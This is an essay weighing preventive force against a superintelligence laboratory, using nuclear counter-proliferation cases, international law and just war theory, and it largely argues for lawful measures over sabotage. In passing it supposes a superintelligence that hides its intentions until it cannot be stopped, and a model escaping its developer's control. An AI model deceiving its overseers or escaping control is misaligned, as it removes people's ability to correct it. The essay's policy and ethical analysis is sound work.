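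The attacks deprived Germany of a lot of heavy water but probably did not delay a German bomb by much. The German army had concluded in 1942 that it could not build one in time to affect the war, and its scientists never got a reactor to work. The Allies confirmed this only when they captured the scientists' papers late in the war. The heavy-water plant mattered partly because the scientists had mistakenly ruled out graphite, which the Americans were using successfully instead. If the Germans had reconsidered, they would no longer have needed the plant.

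### The raid on Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that became known as Osirak. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, explains that France had not supplied the type Iraq asked for, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In December 1979, by then president, he ordered his scientists to build an atomic weapon, although Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbade it.

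Israel therefore had good reason to worry. Its agents had already set off explosions at a French factory in 1979, damaging the reactor cores meant for Iraq, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in under two minutes. According to Fuhrmann, the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam would have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed.

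Many people think the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program long enough to be decisive. Ehud Barak, who later became Israel's prime minister, estimated the delay at as much as fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the American National Security Council, argued that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections prevented it from ever getting one. If that is right, Israel may have prevented a nuclear war with a raid that killed eleven people.

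Reiter thinks the raid gained very little. He begins with how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and the estimates of yearly output varied enormously. The highest estimate in the table comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued. The last column shows how many years the reactor would have needed to make 5 kilograms at each estimated rate.

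| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg, if nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | Under 3 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| The CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, and thought a single warhead would most likely take ten to thirty years. Israel, which carried out the attack, had the highest estimate of any government in the table. The unilateralist's curse would predict this, although Israel also had the most to lose.

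Reiter then argues that somebody would have noticed plutonium production. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

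Critics replied that Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who had worked for Saddam, claimed in 1998 that the Iraqis had expected to fool the inspectors, but by 2003 he conceded, "It was difficult to cheat using that reactor".

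The most worrying part of Reiter's case is that Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after the raid and made it secret. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in detention since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Jafar's teams worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

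Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar conclusion in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). She thinks Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium. She also thinks the raid set off a much more determined effort to get a bomb. The raid also gave outsiders a false sense of security.

Tamsett replies that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Without Osirak, it had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved extremely difficult. Reiter answers that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved weapon design problems they would have faced with either material.

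If Reiter is right about the design problems, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid, so Pollack must be wrong. But this also means that the larger programme had done no harm by then, and the Gulf War stopped it before it could do any.

Reiter's claim that the raid sped up Iraq's weapons programme is weaker than his claim that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Saddam had ordered a bomb eighteen months before the raid and had been at war with Iran since September 1980, so he would probably have expanded the programme to some extent anyway. Much of the evidence also comes from memoirs and interviews of former Iraqi scientists, some of whom accuse one of the others, Hamza, of at least exaggerating.

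### Why the argument about Osirak continues

Measuring the raid's effect requires knowing when Iraq would have built its first bomb without it. Suppose that after the raid, and without the Gulf War, Iraq would have built its first bomb in 1995. A defender of the raid might say that with Osirak intact, Iraq would have fooled the inspectors and had a bomb by 1988, so the raid delayed the bomb by seven years. A critic might say that inspectors would have blocked the reactor and that Saddam would have turned to a secret programme only in 1985, four years later than he did. Iraq would then have built its first bomb in 1999, so the raid brought it forward by four years.

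These dates are invented, but the actual dispute has the same form. Reiter would reject 1988 because of the design problems, and a defender of the raid could answer that scientists who already had plutonium would have worked on the design faster. Reiter considers the objection that successful inspections would eventually have driven Iraq into a secret programme, and replies that the raid did so too, probably sooner. The disagreement is therefore partly about when Saddam Hussein would have decided to start such a programme, and archives are unlikely to settle that.

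The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Nobody in 1981 knew that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and draw in an army that could force inspections on him. Without that invasion, the raid might now be the standard example of an attack that produced a secret arsenal. A minister who hopes to gain a year should therefore be able to say what they expect to happen in that year, such as progress in controlling AI or an agreement with the rival, and how likely it is.

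### A Syrian reactor and a computer worm

In September 2007, Israel bombed a site at al Kibar in Syria, where it believed North Korea was helping to build a reactor. According to Fuhrmann, Israel's prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush refused, and later wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning would create "severe blowback".

Israel faced almost no backlash for its 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate, and has apparently never rebuilt the reactor. Israel waited more than ten years to publicly admit the attack, which probably made it easier for Syria to do nothing. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, and the Islamic State group later held the area around the site for a time, so few people now regret that the reactor is gone.

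The attack on Syria's reactor is probably the best example of preventive force achieving its purpose, and Bush's caution looks mistaken in hindsight. But it remains unclear how close Syria was to a bomb, because outsiders never found a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

The sabotage the minister has in mind looks more like Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Around 2009 it damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz without killing anyone. American officials reportedly thought it had delayed Iran by a year or two. Others doubted it caused any lasting delay, because Iran replaced the machines within about a year and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

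By 2013 Iran had far more centrifuges than before the Stuxnet worm. In 2015 it agreed to remove about two-thirds of them and give up nearly all its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The agreement reduced Iran's nuclear program much more than Stuxnet had, but it lasted only until the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits. Stuxnet may also have given the talks more time to succeed.

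### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably make a bomb in three to six months, according to sources in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2026). *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, thought Iran could do it in 15 days. Part of the difference is that Mossad meant a crude device and the Americans meant a deliverable weapon, but as with Osirak, the government with the more alarming estimate struck first.

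The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. American agencies then raised their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb to between nine months and a year. The strikes added three to nine months, depending on which ends of the old and new ranges are compared. The estimate assumes that Iran tries to build a bomb, which Iran denies wanting, so it does not predict when Iran will have one.

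The estimate rose so little because the most important material survived. Before the strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. A year later, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The agency had stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

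The first attack was especially badly timed, because it began on 13 June 2025, the day inspectors planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant the day before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The visit never took place, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any uranium.

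Inspectors already lacked some of this information before the strikes. They had not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the day before the bombing, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. But until the bombing, inspectors could at least measure the declared uranium.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a much longer war. President Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. But his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote in testimony quoted by TIME (2026) that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. The next day she told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

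After two months of this war, the American estimate was still nine months to a year. According to the Miami Herald article, American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets, and Iran probably kept the remaining uranium too deep underground for bombs to reach. Meanwhile, Iran had choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

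The second attack came eight months after the first, as the erosion argument about readiness to use force would predict. But a government that thought the danger had returned would also have attacked again.

Some assessments are more favourable. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts the delay at three to five years but acknowledges that the uranium remains. Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, reports that the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai also sees a significant delay but thinks Iran can still rebuild. The longer estimates may be for restoring the whole industry, but a first bomb would need only a small part of it. Israel has also killed leading Iranian scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He says in the Miami Herald article that bombs cannot destroy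 knowledge, but that a country can still lose its practical know-how.

Iran's long-term response is still uncertain. It has told the IAEA that talks about monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its parliament has been debating whether to leave the NPT and change its nuclear doctrine (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since the strikes, but outsiders are now much less able to check.

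### What the wider record shows

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it, and looked for what made an attack more likely. In his later survey, Fuhrmann emphasises a history of violent conflict between the two countries and an authoritarian government in the target. Every non-nuclear state that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia and India had also considered or built bombs. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other.

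A superintelligence that nobody could control would be as dangerous in a friendly country as in a hostile one, whereas a bomb is more worrying in an enemy's hands. If governments choose targets as they have in the past, they will attack a hostile rival's laboratory and tolerate an ally's, even when the two are equally likely to kill everyone.

The effect of the attacks is hard to measure. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because they often failed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American bombers did not hit some Iraqi nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed.

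Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and many were repeated raids on the same few programmes. Braut-Hegghammer counts arguably only three attacks before 2011 that singled out nuclear sites, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. Three cases are too few to give a reliable average, especially when experts still dispute what one of them achieved.

### The attacks that never happened

Governments usually attack when they expect to succeed without suffering unacceptable consequences, so past attacks probably make force look more effective than it would be against other programmes. In a hypothetical set of twenty nuclear programmes, an attack would delay each of five easy targets by three years and the other fifteen not at all. If governments attacked only the easy five, historians would find an average delay of three years, whereas the average for all twenty would be nine months.

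The programmes that governments left alone support this. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and the United States came close to attacking North Korea's in 1994. In both cases, the likely military consequences were one reason to hold back. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute. All three countries later tested bombs. None has used one in war, so the disaster people feared has not happened, although luck may have helped and the weapons still exist.

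Selection effects can also make force look less effective than it is. Governments tend to attack the most determined rivals, who are the most likely to rebuild, and sabotage that works may stay secret. The size of these effects is uncertain. Even so, someone planning an unusually difficult attack should not expect it to go as well as easier ones have on average.

### What favoured success

An attack is likely to delay a weapons programme for longer when the programme depends on one scarce facility, the attacker knows where it is, and the owner can't replace it quickly. The delay is more useful if the target retaliates little, since a war could easily do more harm than the delay prevents.

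| Case | One scarce facility? | Did the attacker know where the key parts were? | Slow to replace? | Little retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes | No, it took months | Already at war |
| Osirak | Yes, though a poor source of plutonium | Yes | Yes, France never rebuilt it | Yes |
| Syria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuxnet | No, thousands of centrifuges | Yes | No, about a year | Mostly |
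| Iran, 2025–26 | No, several plants and a stockpile | The plants, but not all the uranium | The plants, probably | No |

Israel had most of these advantages in both Iraq and Syria, yet Iraq responded with a much larger programme, while Syria apparently gave up. The advantages therefore help explain whether an attacker can destroy something important, but not whether the owner will try again. Iraq had oil money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted a bomb even more after the attack.

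Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends largely on how advanced the target is. A country with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and is more committed to doing so, and an attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. In 2011 she warned that bombing Iran might speed up an Iranian bomb.

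Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks which delayed a bomb came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support. If the same pattern held for AI, an effective attack would have to come while the project still looked like ordinary commercial research, when the evidence that it threatened anyone would be weakest.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

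The largest AI computing sites are few and expensive, and replacing many advanced chips could take a long time. A project that lost its main site would probably face a real delay, so the minister's plan is not absurd. But chips, researchers and published methods are spread across many companies and countries, and the project could continue more slowly on smaller or rented computers.

Better methods can also make up for lost chips. Suppose a laboratory's methods become twice as efficient every *T* months, so that it needs half as many chips for the same result. If it loses a fraction *f* of its chips and replaces none, it falls behind by:

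**Delay = *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))**

If *T* is six months, losing half its chips would delay the laboratory by six months, and losing 90% would delay it by about twenty. The formula assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate. It may therefore underestimate the delay, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but any chips the laboratory replaced would shorten it.

Delaying one laboratory also matters less if others are close behind. If a second, equally dangerous laboratory is three months behind the first, setting the first back by a year delays the danger by only three months. Israel did not have this problem with Osirak, because it feared an Iraqi bomb in particular. The minister fears a superintelligence from anyone, so to gain the full year, the plan would have to stop every project less than a year behind.

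An attack that came slightly too late might achieve almost nothing. The strikes on Iran wrecked the enrichment plants but left uranium they had already enriched. A trained AI system is even easier to preserve, because it is a file that its owners can copy and store in several places. Destroying the computers that trained it would make it harder to run on a large scale, but the copies would survive.

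Attackers would probably have worse intelligence than in the nuclear cases. Satellite photographs can show a large computing centre, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An attack could also end whatever contact foreign scientists have with the laboratory, as the strikes on Iran ended most inspections.

The nuclear record is least helpful on retaliation, because almost every attack described here was on a country without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country went ahead. The only attempt to attack a nuclear-armed country in Fuhrmann's survey came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed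 by a wide margin.

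## Who may use force, and what must be tried first

Even if an attack on a foreign laboratory would work and provoke no retaliation, it would still matter who ordered it. A man who locks a burglar in his cellar for two years is a kidnapper, even if a judge would have sentenced the burglar to two years in prison. Unlike the kidnapper, the judge has to hear the burglar's side, apply a rule the burglar could have known beforehand, and give reasons that a higher court can reject.

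The philosopher Ian Fishback describes an exchange between citizens and security professionals. Citizens give up much of their claim to use defensive violence because they can reasonably expect soldiers and police to protect them. The exchange also lowers the chance that an incompetent or overzealous defender will hurt citizens by mistake. The professionals take on more danger and gain a stronger claim to use force.

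Someone who fears superintelligence may answer that the exchange has broken down, since nobody is protecting the public from that danger. The minister could say the same about the world, which has no police force. The complaint may be fair, but the exchange is also meant to protect people from overzealous defenders, and they need that protection more when thousands of frightened people each believe that the authorities have failed.

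### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky's contrast between the tax collector and the bandit is part of a longer argument about what makes force tolerable. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he wants force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A rule can be predictable even if nobody has heard of it, so a government also has to make sure people know the rule. Most people will then obey it, and the government will rarely have to use force.

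He doesn't claim that lawful force is always just. A bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, and a law may require a peasant to hand over two-thirds of the harvest for very little in return, though the peasant at least knows how to avoid being shot.

A ban on superintelligence could meet this standard fairly easily. Yudkowsky would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. People could obey the law simply by not spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. The minister, by contrast, would sabotage a laboratory whose work is legal in its own country. Nobody has told its directors which experiment would provoke the sabotage, so they couldn't choose to avoid it.

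Publishing a warning first would improve the minister's position, but a protection racket can also be predictable. The shopkeepers know who will come, on which day, and how much to pay, but they have no say in the rule and no one to appeal to. Yudkowsky addresses part of this problem by limiting force to a few licensed sources, but somebody then has to decide who grants the licences.

The reader who brought up Charles I accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably and that anyone else who uses force is a vigilante. Charles had raised taxes without Parliament's consent and jailed people who refused to pay, and in 1642 he entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five of its members. The reader thought Parliament's right to fight him did not come from its official standing. The reader added that modern states can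 also be arbitrary, as when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

This seems right as far as it goes, but how the war ended supports Yudkowsky. In December 1648 the army expelled the members of Parliament who wanted to negotiate with the king. The remaining members set up a special court without the consent of the House of Lords, and the court had the king beheaded. Within seven years, people who had taken up arms against arbitrary power were using it themselves. So neither being a government nor having a good complaint against the laboratory makes the minister's sabotage lawful. Under either description, the people affected would need to know the rule and have some way to contest it.

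### International law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states from threatening or using force against one another's territory or independence. The main exception, Article 51, allows "individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs" (quoted in Jeff McMahan, *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*). The Security Council can also authorise force against a threat to international peace. Without the Council's approval, the minister has no case under the wording of Article 51, because the laboratory has not attacked anyone and an accident there would not be an armed attack, even if it killed everyone on Earth.

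Some lawyers think an older and slightly looser rule survives alongside the Charter. The rule comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the boat and set it on fire, and at least one American died. In 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show both that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" and that its force had not been excessive. Britain accepted this standard in 1842 but insisted that it had met it.

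McMahan explains that lawyers still disagree over whether a state may use preemptive force when an attack is imminent, but they agree that preventive war is illegal. The minister could not rely on the *Caroline* standard, which requires a threat that leaves no time for deliberation, because the minister has had several months to deliberate.

This standard works poorly against a danger that gives no warning. If a superintelligence hid its intentions until nobody could stop it, the threat would become "instant" only when it was too late to act. Some lawyers have therefore proposed asking whether the defender is about to lose its last good chance to act. This test suits the laboratory case better, but it is easy to abuse because an attacker can nearly always claim to be about to lose such a chance.

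Begin's government made this kind of argument about Osirak, saying that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it started up because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 19 June 1981, twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, declared Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection.

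The Council imposed no penalty on Israel, and it trusted Iraq too much, since Saddam had already ordered a bomb. Defenders of the raid can reasonably say that the law protected a liar. But the Council could judge only by what inspectors and governments had shown it, and Israel's fears were based on plutonium estimates higher than any other government's. If the Council had accepted those estimates unchecked, any state could have used its own figures to justify bombing a neighbour's reactor.

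The law more readily permits force against an accidental danger when the force harms nobody. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to refloat it failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. International lawyers often cite this as an example of necessity, a defence for a state that breaks an obligation because nothing else would avert a grave and imminent peril. The precedent is limited because the ship was an abandoned wreck, oil was already reaching the coast, and everybody agreed that the oil was harmful. Most lawyers would also deny that necessity can excuse an attack on another country's territory.

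### Whether a preventive war could be just

An act can be illegal and still be right, and McMahan thinks a preventive war could in principle be just. He doubts that imminence matters in itself, because all defence is against future harm. Even an attack in progress may fail, since the attacker might repent or fall ill. Waiting until an attack is imminent is useful mainly because it gives the defender better evidence.

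McMahan illustrates this with a patient who will be completely paralysed for a time, starting in about a week. An old enemy has threatened to murder the patient during the paralysis, and the enemy's diary contains detailed plans. The police think the patient is delusional, and only one hospital has the necessary life support. McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy now, days before the attack, if there really is no other way to survive.

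The laboratory resembles this case in that waiting could make defence impossible. But the patient has read the enemy's plan to kill, whereas the minister has a scientific forecast, which other experts dispute, about an unfinished machine whose builders intend no harm. McMahan concludes that the moral constraints on preventive war are so strict that it would very rarely be justified in practice.

Another objection is that such a rule would be dangerous if every country could follow it. Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that if states could fight whenever a rival's growing power worried them, every shift in the balance of power would be a reason for war. McMahan adds that most people believe the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are not, so even a good rule about preventive war would often be misapplied in good faith. He notes that the Bush administration's main charges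 against Iraq in 2003 were that it had terrible weapons, had recently committed aggression and often made threats, and that these were also true of the United States.

David Luban develops the same worry in *Preventive War* (2004). He judges rules by the results of having everyone follow them, and thinks a general permission for preventive war would make wars too frequent and routine. He allows an exception for threats from rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing capacity to do harm. He excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions, because otherwise the doctrine would justify too many wars. His exception therefore does not cover an accident at a well-meaning laboratory.

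Philosophers have criticized this position from both sides. Henry Shue (2005) objects that Luban's exception largely defends the Bush administration's policy. Randall Dipert reports game-theory simulations in which letting every nation follow a policy of preventive war does not lead to more wars than forbidding it. This could happen if the fear of attack discouraged states from arming. But simulated states follow only the rules their programmers write, and those rules are unlikely to include a misreading of evidence like the one that began the Iraq war.

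Luban's argument depends on consequences, so high enough stakes could in theory overturn it. Suppose a permissive rule caused 20 mistaken wars in a century, each killing a million people, but lowered the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. It would kill 20 million people and save an expected 80 million. However, if each mistaken war had a 1-in-2,000 chance of growing into a nuclear war that killed everyone, the 20 wars would add back the whole percentage point, and the permissive rule would be worse by 20 million lives. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to say which rule is better, but the risk from a war between nuclear powers could easily be higher than 1 in 2,000.

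### Making states answer for their forecasts

International rules could also allow a state to act preventively only under supervision. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose that a government wanting a preventive war should first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the results afterwards. The government would face penalties if that body found it had exaggerated the danger or used too much force. States that had wrongly opposed the action would also face penalties.

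A powerful country might refuse to pay, so they suggest it could deposit money with a third party beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in their 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Council might also veto the review of its own war. To prevent this, they would classify votes on the review as procedural, since the veto does not apply to those. If a veto blocked the original request, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with similar safeguards.

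Before the invasion of Iraq, a government that had to risk a large deposit on its claims about Iraqi weapons would have had a strong reason to check how many of the reports came from one defector. But penalties discourage bluffing more than honest mistakes. A minister who sincerely believes that everyone is about to die will risk $100 billion. The hearing beforehand is therefore more valuable than the fine afterwards, because the minister has to show the evidence to people who may know more about it.

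The penalties would be lopsided, because the review could punish a government for a needless attack but could not punish other states for blocking a necessary one if everyone died as a result. Even after a successful attack, the reviewers would struggle to establish whether the unfinished system would have killed anyone. A public hearing would also warn the laboratory, which might hurry or hide its work. A coalition of democracies would include the United States but not China, so the Chinese government would see one side of an AI race authorising itself to attack the other.

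Some of these problems would be smaller if states agreed to the arrangement before anyone felt threatened. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later considered how such arrangements might supplement the Security Council. For AI, countries could agree in advance what counts as a dangerous project, who may inspect it, and what happens if its owners refuse. The provision for protective actions in the draft treaty on superintelligence is an attempt to do this.

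### Whether anyone at the laboratory is a legitimate target

McMahan's deepest objection to the usual case for preventive war is that it rests on the attacker's fears and leaves out what the targets have done. He considers people liable to force if, because of something they have done, force would not wrong them. He compares preventive war with punishment. Even if prison existed only to protect the public, it would be unjust to jail someone who had not committed an offence. The law does punish some preparations, such as conspiracy, but only because they are themselves wrongful.

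In other work, McMahan holds that people become liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they act without malice. His best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because she chose an activity that she knew had a small chance of killing someone. Many philosophers find this too harsh, since nearly everyone takes risks of that kind.

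Suppose a researcher at the laboratory works on making AI systems slightly cheaper to train. Her work is lawful, her employer has told her about its safeguards, and some scientists she respects agree with her employer. She is one of 2,000 people who will work on the system for two years. She has heard the warnings, so on McMahan's view she may bear a little responsibility, as the driver does.

That would not make violence against her permissible. On McMahan's account, people are liable only to harm that is necessary to avert the threat and proportionate to their responsibility for it. Stopping the driver's car saves the pedestrian it is about to hit. Without the researcher, the project would finish about nine hours late if everyone did an equal share of the work, and in practice her colleagues would probably make up the time. No single researcher "holds the secret to your death", as Yudkowsky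 puts it, so attacking her would wrong her without protecting anyone.

A director who concealed alarming test results would be far more responsible than she is. But violence against the director would still be unnecessary while a court or regulator could stop the project, and someone else would probably take over the director's job. The cleaners, the neighbours and the people who would die in a war over the laboratory have no responsibility. Anyone who harmed them would need a different defence, such as supreme emergency.

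Liability comes in degrees, which helps justify milder measures. The researcher may be liable to lose her project, or to wait six months while inspectors examine it, because these are small burdens and she chose to work on something that might endanger others. A government can impose them without showing that anyone at the laboratory is malicious. Justifying such measures seems a much better use of the idea of liability than arguing over whom it would be permissible to hurt.

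### What to try before force

When the United States voted to condemn the Osirak raid, its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said it did so solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Philosophers call this requirement last resort. Lango accepts that a sufficiently threatening state with weapons of mass destruction could give others a just cause for preventive war, but insists that the war must also satisfy the other just war principles, including last resort.

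"Last resort" is too vague to be much use without a list of what to try first. For AI research, a rough order could begin with measures that developers are free to refuse and end with ones that bind whole countries.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it could change | When it has run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Anyone | The developers' own decision | They have heard the best evidence, answered it and carried on |
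| Disclosure | Employees, outside researchers, governments | What regulators and the public know | People with the power to act have the evidence and still do nothing |
| Lawful protest | Anyone in a free country | The political cost of doing nothing | Officials have had time to respond and have refused |
| Court orders | Governments, and sometimes people at risk | One project, fairly quickly | No law covers the danger, or the laboratory is outside the court's reach |
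| Licensing | Legislatures | Every project in one country, before it starts | The research continues abroad |
| Export controls | Countries that make scarce equipment | Foreign projects that depend on it | The project can make or buy its own |
| Treaties | States | Projects in every country that joins | A state refuses to join, or cheats |

The measures from court orders onwards are also coercive, because police or customs officers can enforce them. Unlike the targets of sabotage, the people subject to these measures are told beforehand what they must do and can challenge them. A private person can ask a government to use these measures but cannot carry them out alone if the government declines.

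The earlier measures are easy to try, and some may work better than angry people expect. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 90% confident that peaceful protests probably work. Another objected that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. That is a reasonable worry about comparisons between peaceful and violent protest, but it does not show that peaceful protest fails.

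The later measures matter because the danger crosses borders. Yudkowsky told supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The supporters later added a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without similar rules. Export controls can affect a foreign project without force, but they also give the foreign government a reason to develop its own chips, which would make the controls ineffective. A treaty avoids this problem only if all the main AI countries want it. Yudkowsky cites the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on them despite their hostility.

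The order shows which measures to prefer, but a government shouldn't wait for each to fail before starting the next. Suppose persuasion takes two months, a court case six months, a licensing law a year and a treaty three years. Trying them one after another would take 56 months, but starting them all at once would take 36. If the government waits until the laboratory is months from success, there may well be too little time for a treaty.

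Last resort also does not require anyone to try something hopeless. McMahan's version of the condition is met if peaceful means have failed or seem likely to fail. This is sensible, but it lets the minister predict failure and go straight to sabotage. A fair check would require the minister to name the peaceful measure being ruled out, give evidence that it could not work in time, and get the opinion of someone who knows the laboratory's government and does not want the attack to happen.

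### Anthropic's draft bill and proof in court

In 2026 Americans could not agree on how court orders and licensing should work, though these may sound much easier than a treaty. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

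The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

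The bill has some virtues that the minister's plan lacks. A company would know the rule, could argue its side before a judge, and would not lose its product because an official disliked it. That last protection addresses a real risk, since Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". Anyone who takes the example of Charles I seriously should want the government to prove its case somewhere.

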